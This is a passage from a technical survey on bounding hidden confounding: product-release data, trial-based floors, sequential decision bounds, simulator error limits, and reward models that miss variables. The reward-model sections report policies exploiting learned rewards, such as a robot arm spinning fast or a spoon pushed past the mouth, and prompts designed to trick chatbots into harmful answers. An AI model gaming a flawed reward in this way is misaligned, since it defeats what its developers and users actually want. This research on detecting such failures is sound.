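Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, checked whether sensitivity analysis would have warned analysts about a real error. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random 2.6% of about 435,000 devices. In the same two weeks, users of about 445,000 similar devices could choose whether to turn the feature on, and 4.5% of these devices had it on. The experiment provides the correct estimate of the feature's effect, and the opt-in data correspond to the log.

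For a general measure of performance, Young and Dillon's preferred method estimated an effect of 0.206 from the opt-in data, after dropping devices that were very unlikely to have the feature. The experiment gave 0.210, and a raw comparison of the same opt-in devices gave 0.552. For the outcome that the feature was designed to change, the estimate from the opt-in data was a 54 percentage point fall in probability, compared with 43 in the experiment. None of the five methods they tried came close to the experimental result, and Young and Dillon suspect a missing confounder.

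Sensitivity analysis would have cast doubt on the accurate estimate, which had a robustness value of 1.31%, rather than the inaccurate one, which had a value of 74.8%. Both figures assume a correlation of 0.5 between the hidden variable's effects on adoption and on the outcome. Recorded variables were also a poor guide to how strong a hidden variable could be. The strongest recorded confounder for general performance was how long the device had been in use. A hidden variable of that strength would have moved the estimate for the targeted outcome by about 1 point, but the actual error was 11.

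A robustness value depends heavily on the size of the effect. The effect on general performance was about 0.03 standard deviations, so even a weak confounder could have erased it. The effect on the targeted outcome was so large that no plausible confounder could reduce it to zero, and the experiment confirmed that it wasn't zero. But a company deciding whether a feature is worth its cost needs to know how large the effect is, and a confounder much too weak to account for the whole 54-point effect could still cause an 11-point error in the estimate.

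Young and Dillon recommend testing estimates against other values as well as zero, such as the effect at which an action stops being worth taking. They also recommend checking how well the recorded variables predict the outcome. Among devices with the feature, their model predicted the targeted outcome barely better than guessing. A hidden variable could therefore be strong, and the recorded variables are a poor guide to how strong. In an older set of job-training data, the estimates that looked most fragile were also the most biased, so apparent fragility sometimes indicates bias.

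### A floor from a randomised trial

A developer who can run even a small trial can rule out some values of Γ. De Bartolomeis and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. Estimate the effect of the action from the trial, in which chance decides who gets it.
2. Pick a Γ and use the log to calculate the range of effects that it allows.
3. Reject that Γ if the trial's estimate lies outside the range by more than chance would explain.
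4. Start at Γ = 1 and increase it until the test no longer rejects. The first value that survives is a lower bound on the true confounding strength.

With a 5% significance level and enough data, the result is at or below the true strength at least 95% of the time. This requires that the trial assigns actions at random, that the log includes the kinds of cases the trial covers, and that cases with the same recorded variables have the same average effect in both. If somebody polished the floor between the logging and the trial, the method could mistake the change in the floor for confounding.

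Suppose the engineer picks the corridor robot's speed at random on a very large number of runs. The trial then reveals the true success rates, with fast driving 2 points worse than slow. By the calculation in the last section, the log allows the advantage of fast driving to be as low as

14.8/Γ − 1.9Γ − 0.2 percentage points.

At Γ = 3, the lower end of the range is about −1, so the range excludes the trial's result and the test rejects Γ = 3. The lower end reaches −2 at Γ = 3.3, which is the smallest value the test does not reject.

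The fast runs alone give a higher minimum for Γ. For their success rate to fall from 92.7% to 78%, the 54 failures in the log must represent 220 of every 1,000 runs, or 4.07 each. The highest weight a fast run can have in the model is 1 + 0.351Γ, so Γ must be at least 8.7. Comparing only the difference between speeds gives a lower minimum because part of the error could then lie in the estimate for slow driving, which was in fact correct. However, using the fast runs alone requires the stronger assumption that the success rate at each speed is the same in the trial as in the log.

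Even 8.7 is only about a third of the true Γ. Of the 54 failures, 18 happened on wet floors, where each fast run represents 10 runs, and 36 happened on dry floors, where each represents 1.1. The trial measures only their average weight, 4.07. The smallest Γ that can produce this average gives every failure the same weight, but the true Γ depends on the most extreme runs, so more trial runs would not close the gap.

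Fewer trial runs would lower the floor for the difference. With 500 runs at each speed and the same success rates, it drops to about 2.1, even without allowing for sampling error in the log. An engineer who treated this floor as an estimate of the true strength would wrongly conclude that the true strength was below the critical value.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with a true strength of 5. Their tests did not reject values above 5 but seldom rejected values just below it, so the lower bound on the strength was rather loose. The bound rose with more data and when the hidden variable was more closely related to the outcome. If the hidden variable biases the estimate as much as its strength permits, the bound approaches the true value as the data grow. If the variable is unrelated to the outcome, the bound approaches 1, however strongly the variable influenced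 the actions.

They also applied the method to the hormone-therapy data, with 16,608 women from the trial and 33,511 from the observational study. An important hidden variable was how long ago a woman had started taking hormones. They ran the analysis on all the women, then again without those who had used hormones before, and flagged a result as unreliable if the floor exceeded the critical value.

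| Outcome | Women included | Critical value | Floor from the trial | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | All | 1.164 | 1.224 | Yes |
| Heart disease | No previous use | 1.017 | 1.009 | No |
| Stroke | All | 1.172 | 1.207 | Yes |
| Stroke | No previous use | 1.017 | 1.052 | Yes |

This agrees with epidemiologists' earlier conclusion that accounting for the time since a woman started hormones largely resolves the conflict over heart disease, while other confounders seem to remain for stroke. A test for any confounding at all would have flagged all four results. But the one result that passed did so by a margin of 0.008, which chance could easily reverse. The table also shows that whether a value of Γ is small depends on the setting. A strength of 1.2 was enough to cancel the apparent protection against heart disease, though it is far below the corridor's 25.6.

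Since the trial already shows which action is better on average, the floor is mainly useful for other questions about the same log, such as whether fast driving is better with heavy loads, which the trial rarely included. De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest comparing the floor with the critical value for each such subgroup. If the floor is higher, the subgroup's result is doubtful. It may still be correct, because Γ describes the most confounded situation in the log, which may be outside that subgroup. The result may also be wrong when the floor is lower than the critical value. The method misses confounding that cancels out on average, and confounding could be arbitrarily strong in cases unlike those in the trial, so a trial of this kind never gives an upper limit on Γ.

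### Describing the hidden variable directly

Choosing Γ is also difficult because few people have intuitions about odds ratios. Jun and Zincenko (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders*, criticise limits like Γ as less transparent than an explicit model of the confounder. They argue that analysts can't judge how likely a departure from "no hidden confounding" is until they understand what it would mean in practice.

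An engineer can make Γ more concrete by naming a candidate hidden variable. If the operators say that they drive fast on about one wet run in ten, the engineer can calculate the right Γ without a trial. But this works only if somebody has thought of the variable and the operators describe their habits accurately.

Jun and Zincenko instead assume that the population consists of a limited number of hidden types, such as workers with different levels of skill. Within a type, outcomes under each action follow a normal distribution around that type's average. The outcomes of treated people are therefore a mixture of bell curves, and so are those of untreated people. With enough data, an analyst can work out how many curves each mixture contains and where they are centred, but not which treated and untreated curves belong to the same type.

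In the example, the untreated curves are centred on 0 and 1 and the treated curves on 1 and 2. If there are only two types of people, there are two ways to match the untreated curves to the treated ones. Treatment may raise everybody's outcome by 1, or it may raise one type's by 2 and leave the other's unchanged. With the example's proportions, the average effect is then either 1 or 4/3. If there are three or four types, it can be almost anything between 2/3 and 5/3. The true model has three types and an average effect of 4/3.

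The number of types takes the place of Γ, and the data limit it. With *a* curves in one group and *b* in the other, the number of types is at least the larger of *a* and *b* and at most *a* × *b*. The range of possible effects stops widening once there are *a* + *b* − 1 types, so an analyst has only a few cases to check. In a well-known job-training dataset, two, three or four types were possible. A standard regression put the effect of training at about 0.07. With two types, the effect was either 0.28 or 0.56, and with three or four, the range was as wide as the model allows.

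Whether a workforce has two or three relevant types is easier to discuss than whether Γ is 2 or 4. But the number of types doesn't measure how strongly they influence decisions. The corridor has only two types of run, wet and dry, yet its confounding is severe. The method also relies on the shape of the outcome distribution to separate the types, and a success-or-failure outcome has no shape to analyse. A 92.7% success rate on fast runs could come from one type of run or from twenty, so we could not tell from the corridor log that there are two.

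## Bounding the effect over a sequence of decisions

When a robot chooses a speed for every metre, a hidden variable can influence each choice in the log. The standard correction for estimating how a new policy would have done multiplies the weights of all the choices in a run, so errors in the weights multiply too. If each weight can be wrong by a factor of up to Γ = 1.5, the weight of a ten-step run can be wrong by a factor of up to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. At Γ = 2, that factor rises to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

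*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the actions have no effect. In a corridor version, half the runs carry a sturdy parcel that always arrives intact, and half carry a fragile one that always breaks. The log omits the type of parcel. Operators choose a speed for each of ten metres, driving fast 55% of the time with a sturdy parcel and 45% with a fragile one, which is a confounding strength of about 1.5. Among runs that were fast throughout, sturdy parcels are about 7.4 times as common as fragile ones. An engineer would therefore estimate that always driving fast delivers 88% of parcels intact and always driving slowly delivers 12%. The true figure for both is 50%. With a single metre, the estimates would have been 55% and 45%.

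### When only one decision is confounded

Sometimes the hidden variable affects only one decision, and the developer knows which. For example, an unrecorded illness may influence whether a patient with sepsis gets antibiotics on arrival, while later treatment follows protocols based on recorded measurements. Γ then enters the calculation once, however long the treatment lasts.

A crude bound for this case divides the whole estimate by Γ, if rewards are positive. Namkoong and colleagues get a much tighter one by separating the cases in which the recorded decision-maker took the action from those in which they did something else. The outcomes of the former are in the log. For the latter, a regression makes a pessimistic prediction by minimising

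½(Γz₋² + z₊²),

where z is the actual outcome minus the predicted one, z₋ is the size of the error when the prediction is too high, and z₊ its size when the prediction is too low. Predictions that are too high cost Γ times as much, so the regression settles below the average.

For the single choice in the original corridor log, fast runs succeed 92.7% of the time, and at Γ = 2 the pessimistic prediction is 86.4%. Operators drove fast on 74% of runs, so always driving fast succeeds on at least 0.74 × 92.7% + 0.26 × 86.4% = 91.1% of runs. The crude bound guarantees only 46.4%. (The 91.1% is slightly above the 90.8% in the earlier table because these researchers use Rosenbaum's definition of Γ, under which the same number is a stronger assumption.)

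The method was tested on a sepsis simulator with 1,440 states, up to five decisions, and a reward of 1 for discharge and −1 for death. The policies differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. In data with a true confounding strength of 5, the method showed that giving antibiotics was better for any Γ up to 5.6, while the crude bound showed this only up to 1.75.

The other study used a simulator based on a real trial with minimally verbal autistic children. It compared giving every child a speech-generating device with an adaptive policy, which began with a therapist's language sessions and added the device after 12 weeks for children who responded slowly. The hidden variable was the clinicians' unrecorded sense of which children the device would help. In one setting, the adaptive policy was worse but looked better in ordinary estimates when the true confounding strength was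 2. The new bounds showed that confounding could explain the apparent advantage. In another setting, the adaptive policy was better, and the bounds confirmed this up to Γ = 4.2. When the data contained no confounding, the critical value was 2.78 with the new bounds and 1.32 with the crude bound.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) summarises these studies as certifying policies up to a Γ above five when one decision is confounded, but giving uninformative bounds near 1.5 when every decision is. Only the sepsis result is above five. The low values, 1.75 and 1.32, come from the crude bound for one confounded decision, not from confounding at every decision. The argument that bounds become uninformative when every decision is confounded rests on compounding like that in the parcel example, so the Γ at which this happens depends on the number of steps.

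The method also needs enough recorded runs that resemble what the new policy would do. Namkoong and colleagues found that this became a problem beyond about ten steps. In the parcel example, only about one run in 700 is fast throughout, so a log of 1,000 runs would contain one or two. Extending the bound to even a few confounded decisions would require a different method, because the optimisation problem would no longer be convex and a search might stop before reaching the worst case.

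### When the hidden variable changes at every step

Confounding at every decision is less damaging if the hidden variable takes an independent value each time. Suppose the robot makes ten runs in a row, and whether the floor is wet on each run is independent of the other runs. The estimate from the log is that always driving fast would give an expected 9.27 successes. Under the marginal sensitivity model with Γ = 1.5, the success rate on each run is at least 91.8%, so the expected number of successes is at least 9.18.

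Multiplying the weights gives a much weaker guarantee of only 3.7 successes. At the operators' propensity of 0.74, the correct weight of a fast run can be up to 8.7% lower than the estimated weight, which compounds to up to 60% lower over ten runs. The multiplied bound is too cautious because it assumes the effect of the operators' hidden information could build up from one run to the next, which is not possible in this case.

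*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) explains that the recorded states then form their own Markov decision process, although its true transition probabilities are uncertain. A developer can therefore work backwards from the last step. At each step, they find the weights within the limits set by Γ that minimize the immediate reward plus the value of later steps, then use that minimum in the calculation for the step before. The bounds still widen with the number of steps, since each step adds its own worst case.

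For systems that run indefinitely, Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, avoid long products of weights by using one ratio per state, w(s), which is how often the new policy would visit state s divided by how often the recorded policy did. The new policy's long-run average reward is the average of w(s) times the reward over the log. Under these ratios, the new policy must enter each state as often as it leaves it. Because the true propensities are unknown, many sets of ratios meet this condition, and the method searches them for the highest and lowest average reward. In a two-state example, the bounds at Γ = 3, the true confounding strength, contained the true value of 1.5. The search is difficult even for small problems, and an approximate search that misses the worst case gives bounds that are too narrow.

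A hidden variable can bias estimates even if it changes at every step, because its effects don't average out. In Rawat's example, an engine's chance of degrading in each period is 30% or 70%, depending on a hidden grade that is redrawn every period. The manager keeps the engine more often when the chance is 70%, so kept engines in the log degrade 60% of the time. If the manager always kept the engine, the rate would be 50%. This error lowers the estimated value of a sensible replacement policy from 5.34 to 4.74, no matter how many periods the log covers.

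### When the hidden variable persists

Weather usually lasts for a whole run, and a user's identity stays the same across all their interactions. Bruns-Smith notes that hidden variables in medicine, such as social class or an undocumented chronic illness, are almost always persistent too.

Kallus and Zhou require w(s) to be the same whatever the value of the hidden variable. This generally fails for a variable that is fixed for each individual, although they write that it holds. Suppose the robot skids on 60% of fast metres and 10% of slow ones when the floor is wet, and on 10% of metres at either speed when it is dry. The operators drive fast on 10% of wet metres, so they skid on 15% of wet metres, while a robot that always drives fast skids on 60%. For the skidding state, w(s) is therefore 4 on a floor that stays wet and 1 on a floor that stays dry. If each metre instead had a 20% chance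 of being wet, independently of the others, w(s) would be 1.8 whether or not the current metre was wet, and the method would apply.

Bruns-Smith compared his bounds, which assume the confounding variable takes a fresh value at each step, with those of Namkoong and colleagues, which allow it to persist. Only the first decision was confounded, and each method received the true confounding strength as that method defines it. The table shows total rewards (higher is better).

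| Test problem | Recorded policy | New policy, ignoring confounding | Guaranteed if the variable is fresh at each step | Guaranteed if it may persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem, 5 steps | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Graph, 4 steps | −0.18 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Simplified mountain car, 20 steps | −18.2 | −15.7 | −16.0 | −64.5 |
| Grid world, 8 steps | −0.50 | −0.36 | −0.41 | −2.39 |

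With a fresh variable, the new policy is guaranteed to beat the recorded one in three of the four problems. If the variable may persist, the guarantee holds only in the graph problem. The difference in definitions explains part of this gap, but the persistent bounds for the last two problems were still unusable when both methods used the same Γ. A developer who assumes a fresh variable without good reason will get bounds that look reassuring but may be wrong. The tests for the Markov property described earlier can help check this assumption.

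Knowledge of the physical system can also tighten the bounds. In addition to the limit Γ on how much the hidden variable can change the odds of each action, Bruns-Smith adds a limit Δ on how much it can change the odds of each next state. In the grid world without this extra limit, the new policy's advantage was no longer guaranteed once Γ reached a value somewhere below 3. With Δ = 2, the guarantee held for every Γ tested, up to 10. The extra limit could be useful in robotics, where an engineer may know how much a wet floor can alter braking but not how operators respond to it.

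*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) sets such a limit separately for each state and treatment. In a sepsis simulation that hides whether patients have diabetes, the paper assumes that diabetes matters as much as the most influential recorded vital sign. This is the yardstick approach from the last section, and it fails in the same way if the hidden variable matters more than anything recorded.

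### Imitating an expert in the worst case

Imitation has a stricter goal than evaluation, because the learner must do at least as well as the expert. In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study what a learner can guarantee when no set of recorded inputs removes the confounding. They assume a hidden variable that takes a fresh value at every step and may affect the expert's action, the reward and the next state.

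If both rewards and transitions are confounded, no policy is guaranteed to match the expert. For any log in which every combination of states, actions and rewards has some chance of occurring, there is an environment that would have produced the same log, but where every policy available to the learner does worse than the expert.

In the corridor example, the worst case consistent with the log is that every run on which the robot departs from the operators' choice fails. Always driving fast then succeeds on 68.6% of runs, and always driving slowly succeeds on 20.8%. The operators' own success rate is the sum of the two, 89.4%, because in this case they picked the right speed on every run where either speed would have worked. A learner that mixes the speeds succeeds on between 20.8% and 68.6% of runs, so it cannot match the operators.

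With several steps, the worst case also affects which states the learner reaches. Suppose an expert takes an action in 60% of visits to a state, and the action leads to a good next state worth 0.8 in 70% of the visits where the expert takes it, and to a bad one worth 0.2 in the rest. If the learner always takes that action, its chance of reaching the good state could be as low as 0.6 × 70% = 42%. The worst-case value of the next state is then 0.45, compared with 0.62 using the logged rate of 70%.

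The theorem is about what can be guaranteed, so a learner could still match the expert in a favourable environment. But in the researchers' experiment with 1,000 random environments, imitators fell short of the expert in every one.

They also propose two algorithms for when only part of the process is confounded. Both extend GAIL, the method described earlier that trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish it from the expert.

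- **Only the reward is confounded.** CAIL-R multiplies the second network's signal to the learner by the expert's propensity for the action. Actions that the expert rarely took count for less, since the log contains little evidence about what happens when somebody else takes them.
- **Only the transitions are confounded.** CAIL-T trains the learner in a pessimistic version of the environment. For each action, it gives every next state the lowest probability that the log allows and assigns what is left over to the worst one, as in the example above.

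The guarantee for each algorithm is conditional. For CAIL-R, the learner minimises the worst-case gap

max over R of Σ R(s, x) P(x | s) [ρ(s) − π(x | s) ρ_π(s)],

where R(s, x) is a possible average reward for the expert's action x in state s, P(x | s) is the expert's propensity, and ρ(s) and ρ_π(s) measure how often the expert and the learner visit the state. The learner is guaranteed to match the expert only if the gap is zero or less.

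That condition is hard to meet. If the developer cannot rule out that the expert earned the maximum reward of 1 at every step, as in the hidden-coin example, the expert's total counts in full while the learner's counts only in proportion to the expert's propensities. The gap then stays above zero unless the expert always acts the same way in each state. The original corridor also fails the condition, even though a run there has only one decision and no transitions to confound. The guarantee therefore depends on what the developer already knows about the reward.

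Ruan and colleagues tested CAIL-R on a simulated driving task in which the expert could see hidden conditions such as a slippery road. It consistently got higher rewards than behavioural cloning and ordinary GAIL. They tested CAIL-T on a simulated treatment task built from intensive-care records, with social class and caregivers' experience as examples of what the records omit. It again did best, and the other methods failed to match the expert. Because these results come from simulations, they do not show that patients would have done better. Slippery roads and social class persist from one step to the next, so both would probably violate the assumption that the hidden variable is drawn afresh at each step.

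### How far a simulator's errors can grow

A policy trained in a simulator has no recorded decision-maker, so Γ does not apply. The corresponding question is how much a policy's value can change when the simulator gets rewards and transitions slightly wrong. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, gives an upper limit. It applies to a simulator and a real environment that have the same states and actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, so the highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ). If average rewards differ by at most ε_R and transition probabilities by at most ε, then

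|real value − simulated value| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real environment assign to any set of next states. With γ = 0.99, correct rewards and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 99 on a scale that only goes up to 100, so an error of one percentage point per step leaves almost no guarantee.

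Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the classic limit is too loose because it lets the simulator go wrong by another ε at every step, even after the total exceeds 100% of the probability. They instead track how much the simulated and real distributions of states overlap. At least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps it is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. After 100 steps with a 1% error, that is 37%. Adding up the steps gives

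|real value − simulated value| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

In the example, this limit is 49.7 instead of 99. No better general limit is possible, because some environments reach it. Suppose a simulated robot earns 1 at every step forever, but a real one has a 1% chance per step of a breakdown that stops it for good. Its value is 100 in the simulator and 50.3 in reality, so omitting the breakdown causes an error of 49.7. To guarantee an error of at most 5 in this setting, every transition probability would have to be correct to within about 0.05 percentage points.

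The limit applies to one fixed policy. A developer usually picks the policy that does best in the simulator, and Lobel and Parr show that this policy can fall short of the policy that does best in the real environment by up to twice the limit, or 99.5 out of 100 in the example. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that tighter analysis won't help much more and that improvements have to come from how developers train the simulator.

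Missing features also make ε hard to find. The always-dry simulator's success probability for fast driving is wrong by 17 percentage points, and the developer cannot detect that error without some real runs. If wetness also lasts and the robot cannot sense it, the real corridor is not a Markov decision process in the robot's own states, so the lemma does not apply directly.

### Combining simulated and real runs

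A few real runs can correct an estimate made from many simulated ones. The developer runs the robot in the real corridor, then repeats each run in the simulator with the same load and starting position. The simulator's error is estimated by subtracting each real result from its simulated counterpart and averaging the differences. Subtracting this error from the average of a much larger set of simulated runs gives an estimate of real performance. Because each real run shows the result of a whole sequence of decisions, the developer doesn't have to bound the error at each step and then compound those bounds over the sequence.

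Suppose the engineer has 10,000 fast runs from the always-dry simulator, 95% of which succeed, and 100 matched pairs of simulated and real runs. The two results in a pair differ only when a wet floor ruins a run that would have succeeded on a dry one, which happens on 17% of runs. If 17 of the 100 pairs differ, the estimate is 95% − 17% = 78%, which equals the true success rate. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error.

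| Evidence | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 real runs alone | ±8.1 points |
| 100 pairs and the always-dry simulator | ±7.4 points |
| 100 pairs and a simulator with wet floors that is wrong on 4% of runs | ±4.0 points |

The always-dry simulator reduces the number of real runs the engineer needs by less than a fifth, because wet floors cause most of the failures and the simulator does not predict them. With the better simulator, 100 pairs are as informative as about 410 real runs. A missing feature does not bias this kind of estimate, but it removes much of the benefit of simulation.

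The real runs have to be a random sample of the conditions in deployment. A hundred runs on one rainy morning are close to a single observation of the weather, so the margins in the table would be far too small. Even a random sample can miss rare conditions, as can an expert who watches the robot for blind spots. If all 100 pairs agreed, the simulator could still be wrong on up to about 3% of real runs.

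## Checking a reward model for variables it never saw

Correcting a simulator with real runs requires knowing how well each real run went. This is easy for a task like parcel delivery, where the parcel either arrives or doesn't. Many tasks have no such measurement, so developers train a reward model on human comparisons and rely on its scores. If the reward model is missing a feature, developers may check the policy with the same faulty scores they used to train it.

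### Where a variable can drop out

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each behaviour or answer a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The difference between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. If raters prefer A 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and A scores ln 3 = 1.10 higher. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

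The causal diagram has two branches:

- **The label:** behaviour and circumstances → what the rater saw → preference ← the rater's goals and state
- **The score:** behaviour and circumstances → the reward model's input → score

A reward model can lack a variable in three ways. Its input may omit something the rater saw, like the puddle in the corridor videos. The rater may not have seen the puddle either, because the camera pointed elsewhere. Or the record may omit something about the rater, such as whether they care more about speed or noise.

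### Accurate reward models, failed robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) describe *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* as the first systematic study of these failures. In their three simulated tasks, a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a person with a spoon, or scratches an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they replaced some of an expert policy's actions with random ones to get runs of varying quality. They used a known true reward, rather than human raters, to label the better run in each pair. They then trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons per task and trained a policy to maximise its scores.

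| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward | Learned reward's score for each policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

This is reward misidentification, in which a learned reward has low test error but produces bad behaviour when a policy maximises it. All 52,326 comparisons are pairings of the same 324 runs, so they cover only the situations that those runs reached.

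The reward models in these experiments received every relevant variable as input. The reaching arm learned to spin very fast because high joint speeds were slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. Removing such nuisance variables from the input drastically improved reaching. It didn't help with feeding, where the model had learned the wrong relationship between reward and a variable that does matter. In most recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned that moving further in that direction was always better, even past the mouth and behind the person's head.

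The reward model for scratching failed even when it had every relevant measurement and no nuisance variables. A proper scratch depends on contact, movement and force together. Performance improved greatly only when the researchers added an input that directly recorded whether the robot had scratched. A feature can therefore be missing in practice even though the model could in principle compute it from its inputs.

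Tien and colleagues also tested a feature that was actually missing. When they hid the state of the food from the feeding reward model, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. (The 97.3% comes from a different experiment than the 60.3% in the table, apparently one with a larger reward network.) The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so the robot can do the task without that information as long as its training reward reflects what happens to the food. A developer who checked only whether the policy had enough information to act would have missed the problem.

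### Symptoms a developer can check

One check is gradient saliency, which measures how much the model's score would change if each input changed slightly at each moment of a run. In the feeding task, the effect of moving the spoon forward should reverse once it passes the mouth, but in the learned reward the effect hardly changed. When the food was hidden from the model, it put more weight on one joint angle and two components of the robot's action, none of which affect the true reward. These weights show that something is wrong, but not that a variable is missing, because irrelevant inputs also gained weight in the experiments where no variable was missing.

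A developer can also measure how far the policy has moved from the reward model's training data. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the policy's states and actions from those in the training data, and used its outputs to estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. In the feeding task, the estimate was 4.7 when the reward model saw all the relevant features and 45.7 when the food was hidden. Small differences are harder to interpret. Removing nuisance variables from the same task raised the divergence from 4.7 to 7.0, although those variables did not cause the main error. A large shift can show the developer where to collect new comparisons. Penalising the shift during training made performance worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too.

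The most useful check is to use the learned reward to score both the trained policy and a policy known to be good. In the table, the bad policy scores higher every time, so the reward is at fault. In another task, with a simulated running robot, the policy trained on the learned reward also did badly, but the learned reward gave it 191 and the good policy 816, so reinforcement learning had failed to find the behaviour that the reward model scored highly. This check requires a good policy, or at least good demonstrations, and someone who can recognise them as better.

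### Raters who want different things

Suppose two groups of raters compare answers A and B. The first group prefers A 90% of the time and the second 20%. If half the comparisons come from each group, A wins 55% of them, and the reward model scores it ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 higher than B. But if only 10% of the eventual users share the first group's preferences and the rest share the second's, A would win 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20% = 27% of comparisons and should score 0.99 lower than B. Held-out comparisons would not reveal the error, since they come from the same even mix of raters.

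A 55% win rate could also come from a single group of raters who are almost indifferent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common model of rater differences that gives each rater a parameter for how closely their choices follow a shared reward. This model can represent careless raters, but not two groups with opposite tastes.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call any information that affects the feedback but is absent from the model's input "hidden context". They prove that if raters compare random pairs, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to B, but the reward model ranks B first. This is because A beats each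 of the others 60% of the time, while B beats A 40% of the time and C always, for an average of 70%. If the majority falsely reported A, C, B, the model would rank A first, so raters can gain by misreporting their preferences.

Comparisons also don't show how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20. The average benefit of mentioning it is 3.2 units. If the 20% gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4. In both cases, 80% of comparisons favour leaving the grant out. The researchers prove that no method using only such comparisons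 can always recover the ranking by average benefit, however many comparisons it has.

Their own method predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range means that something outside the input seems to affect how people judge that answer. For a whole dataset, they calculate

r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average variance within answers).

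An r² of 1 means that the answers' text accounts for all the variation in scores. The researchers tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the mix of goals. In a second version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The combined data in the first version and the harmlessness data in the second both scored 0.53, so no fixed threshold separates data with one goal from data with two. A developer can compare r² between parts of a dataset using the same version. Random errors by raters also lower r², so a low value does not prove that a recordable variable is missing.

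Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range can also make the reward model more cautious. The researchers used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A standard model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time. The second version of their method did so 32.1% of the time when it used average scores and 13.4% when it used scores near the bottom of the range. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model. These figures describe reward models, not chatbots trained on them. The method also responds only to disagreement in the data, so unlike inverse reward design, it does not become more cautious about a feature that no comparison contained.

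### When the rater also writes the prompt

In the two-group example, both groups judged the same answers. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out that users often write the prompts whose answers they judge. A user's goals then affect both the prompt and the preference, which makes those goals a hidden confounder. For example, medical experts ask more specialised questions and prefer more technical answers. A reward model may learn that specialised questions deserve technical answers, which would be wrong for a worried patient who asks a specialised question.

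They tested this with the same Anthropic data, in which raters who judged helpfulness mostly saw ordinary requests and raters who judged harmlessness saw attempts to elicit harmful answers. They used artificial labels for the opposite goal to vary how often the prompt type matched the rater's goal in training. The simple model in the table receives the goal as an extra input. The adjusted model has a separate output for each goal and an additional network meant to make the goal harder to infer from its internal representation, much like the task scrubbing used on robot models.

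| Training prompts that match the rater's goal | Accuracy on matching prompts, simple and adjusted | Accuracy on mismatched prompts, simple and adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9%, 66.3% | 60.0%, 63.7% |
| 90% | 64.2%, 68.4% | 55.9%, 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1%, 68.4% | 54.9%, 53.5% |

As the training prompts matched raters' goals more closely, accuracy rose on matched prompts and fell on mismatched ones. The adjusted model helped when the training data contained some mismatched prompts, but without any it did barely better than guessing. All the models received the rater's goal as input, so the experiment doesn't show how well the adjustment would work if the goal were hidden. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters for their reasons, or inferring their goals from earlier interactions. Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove the link between goal and prompt, although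 raters would still disagree.

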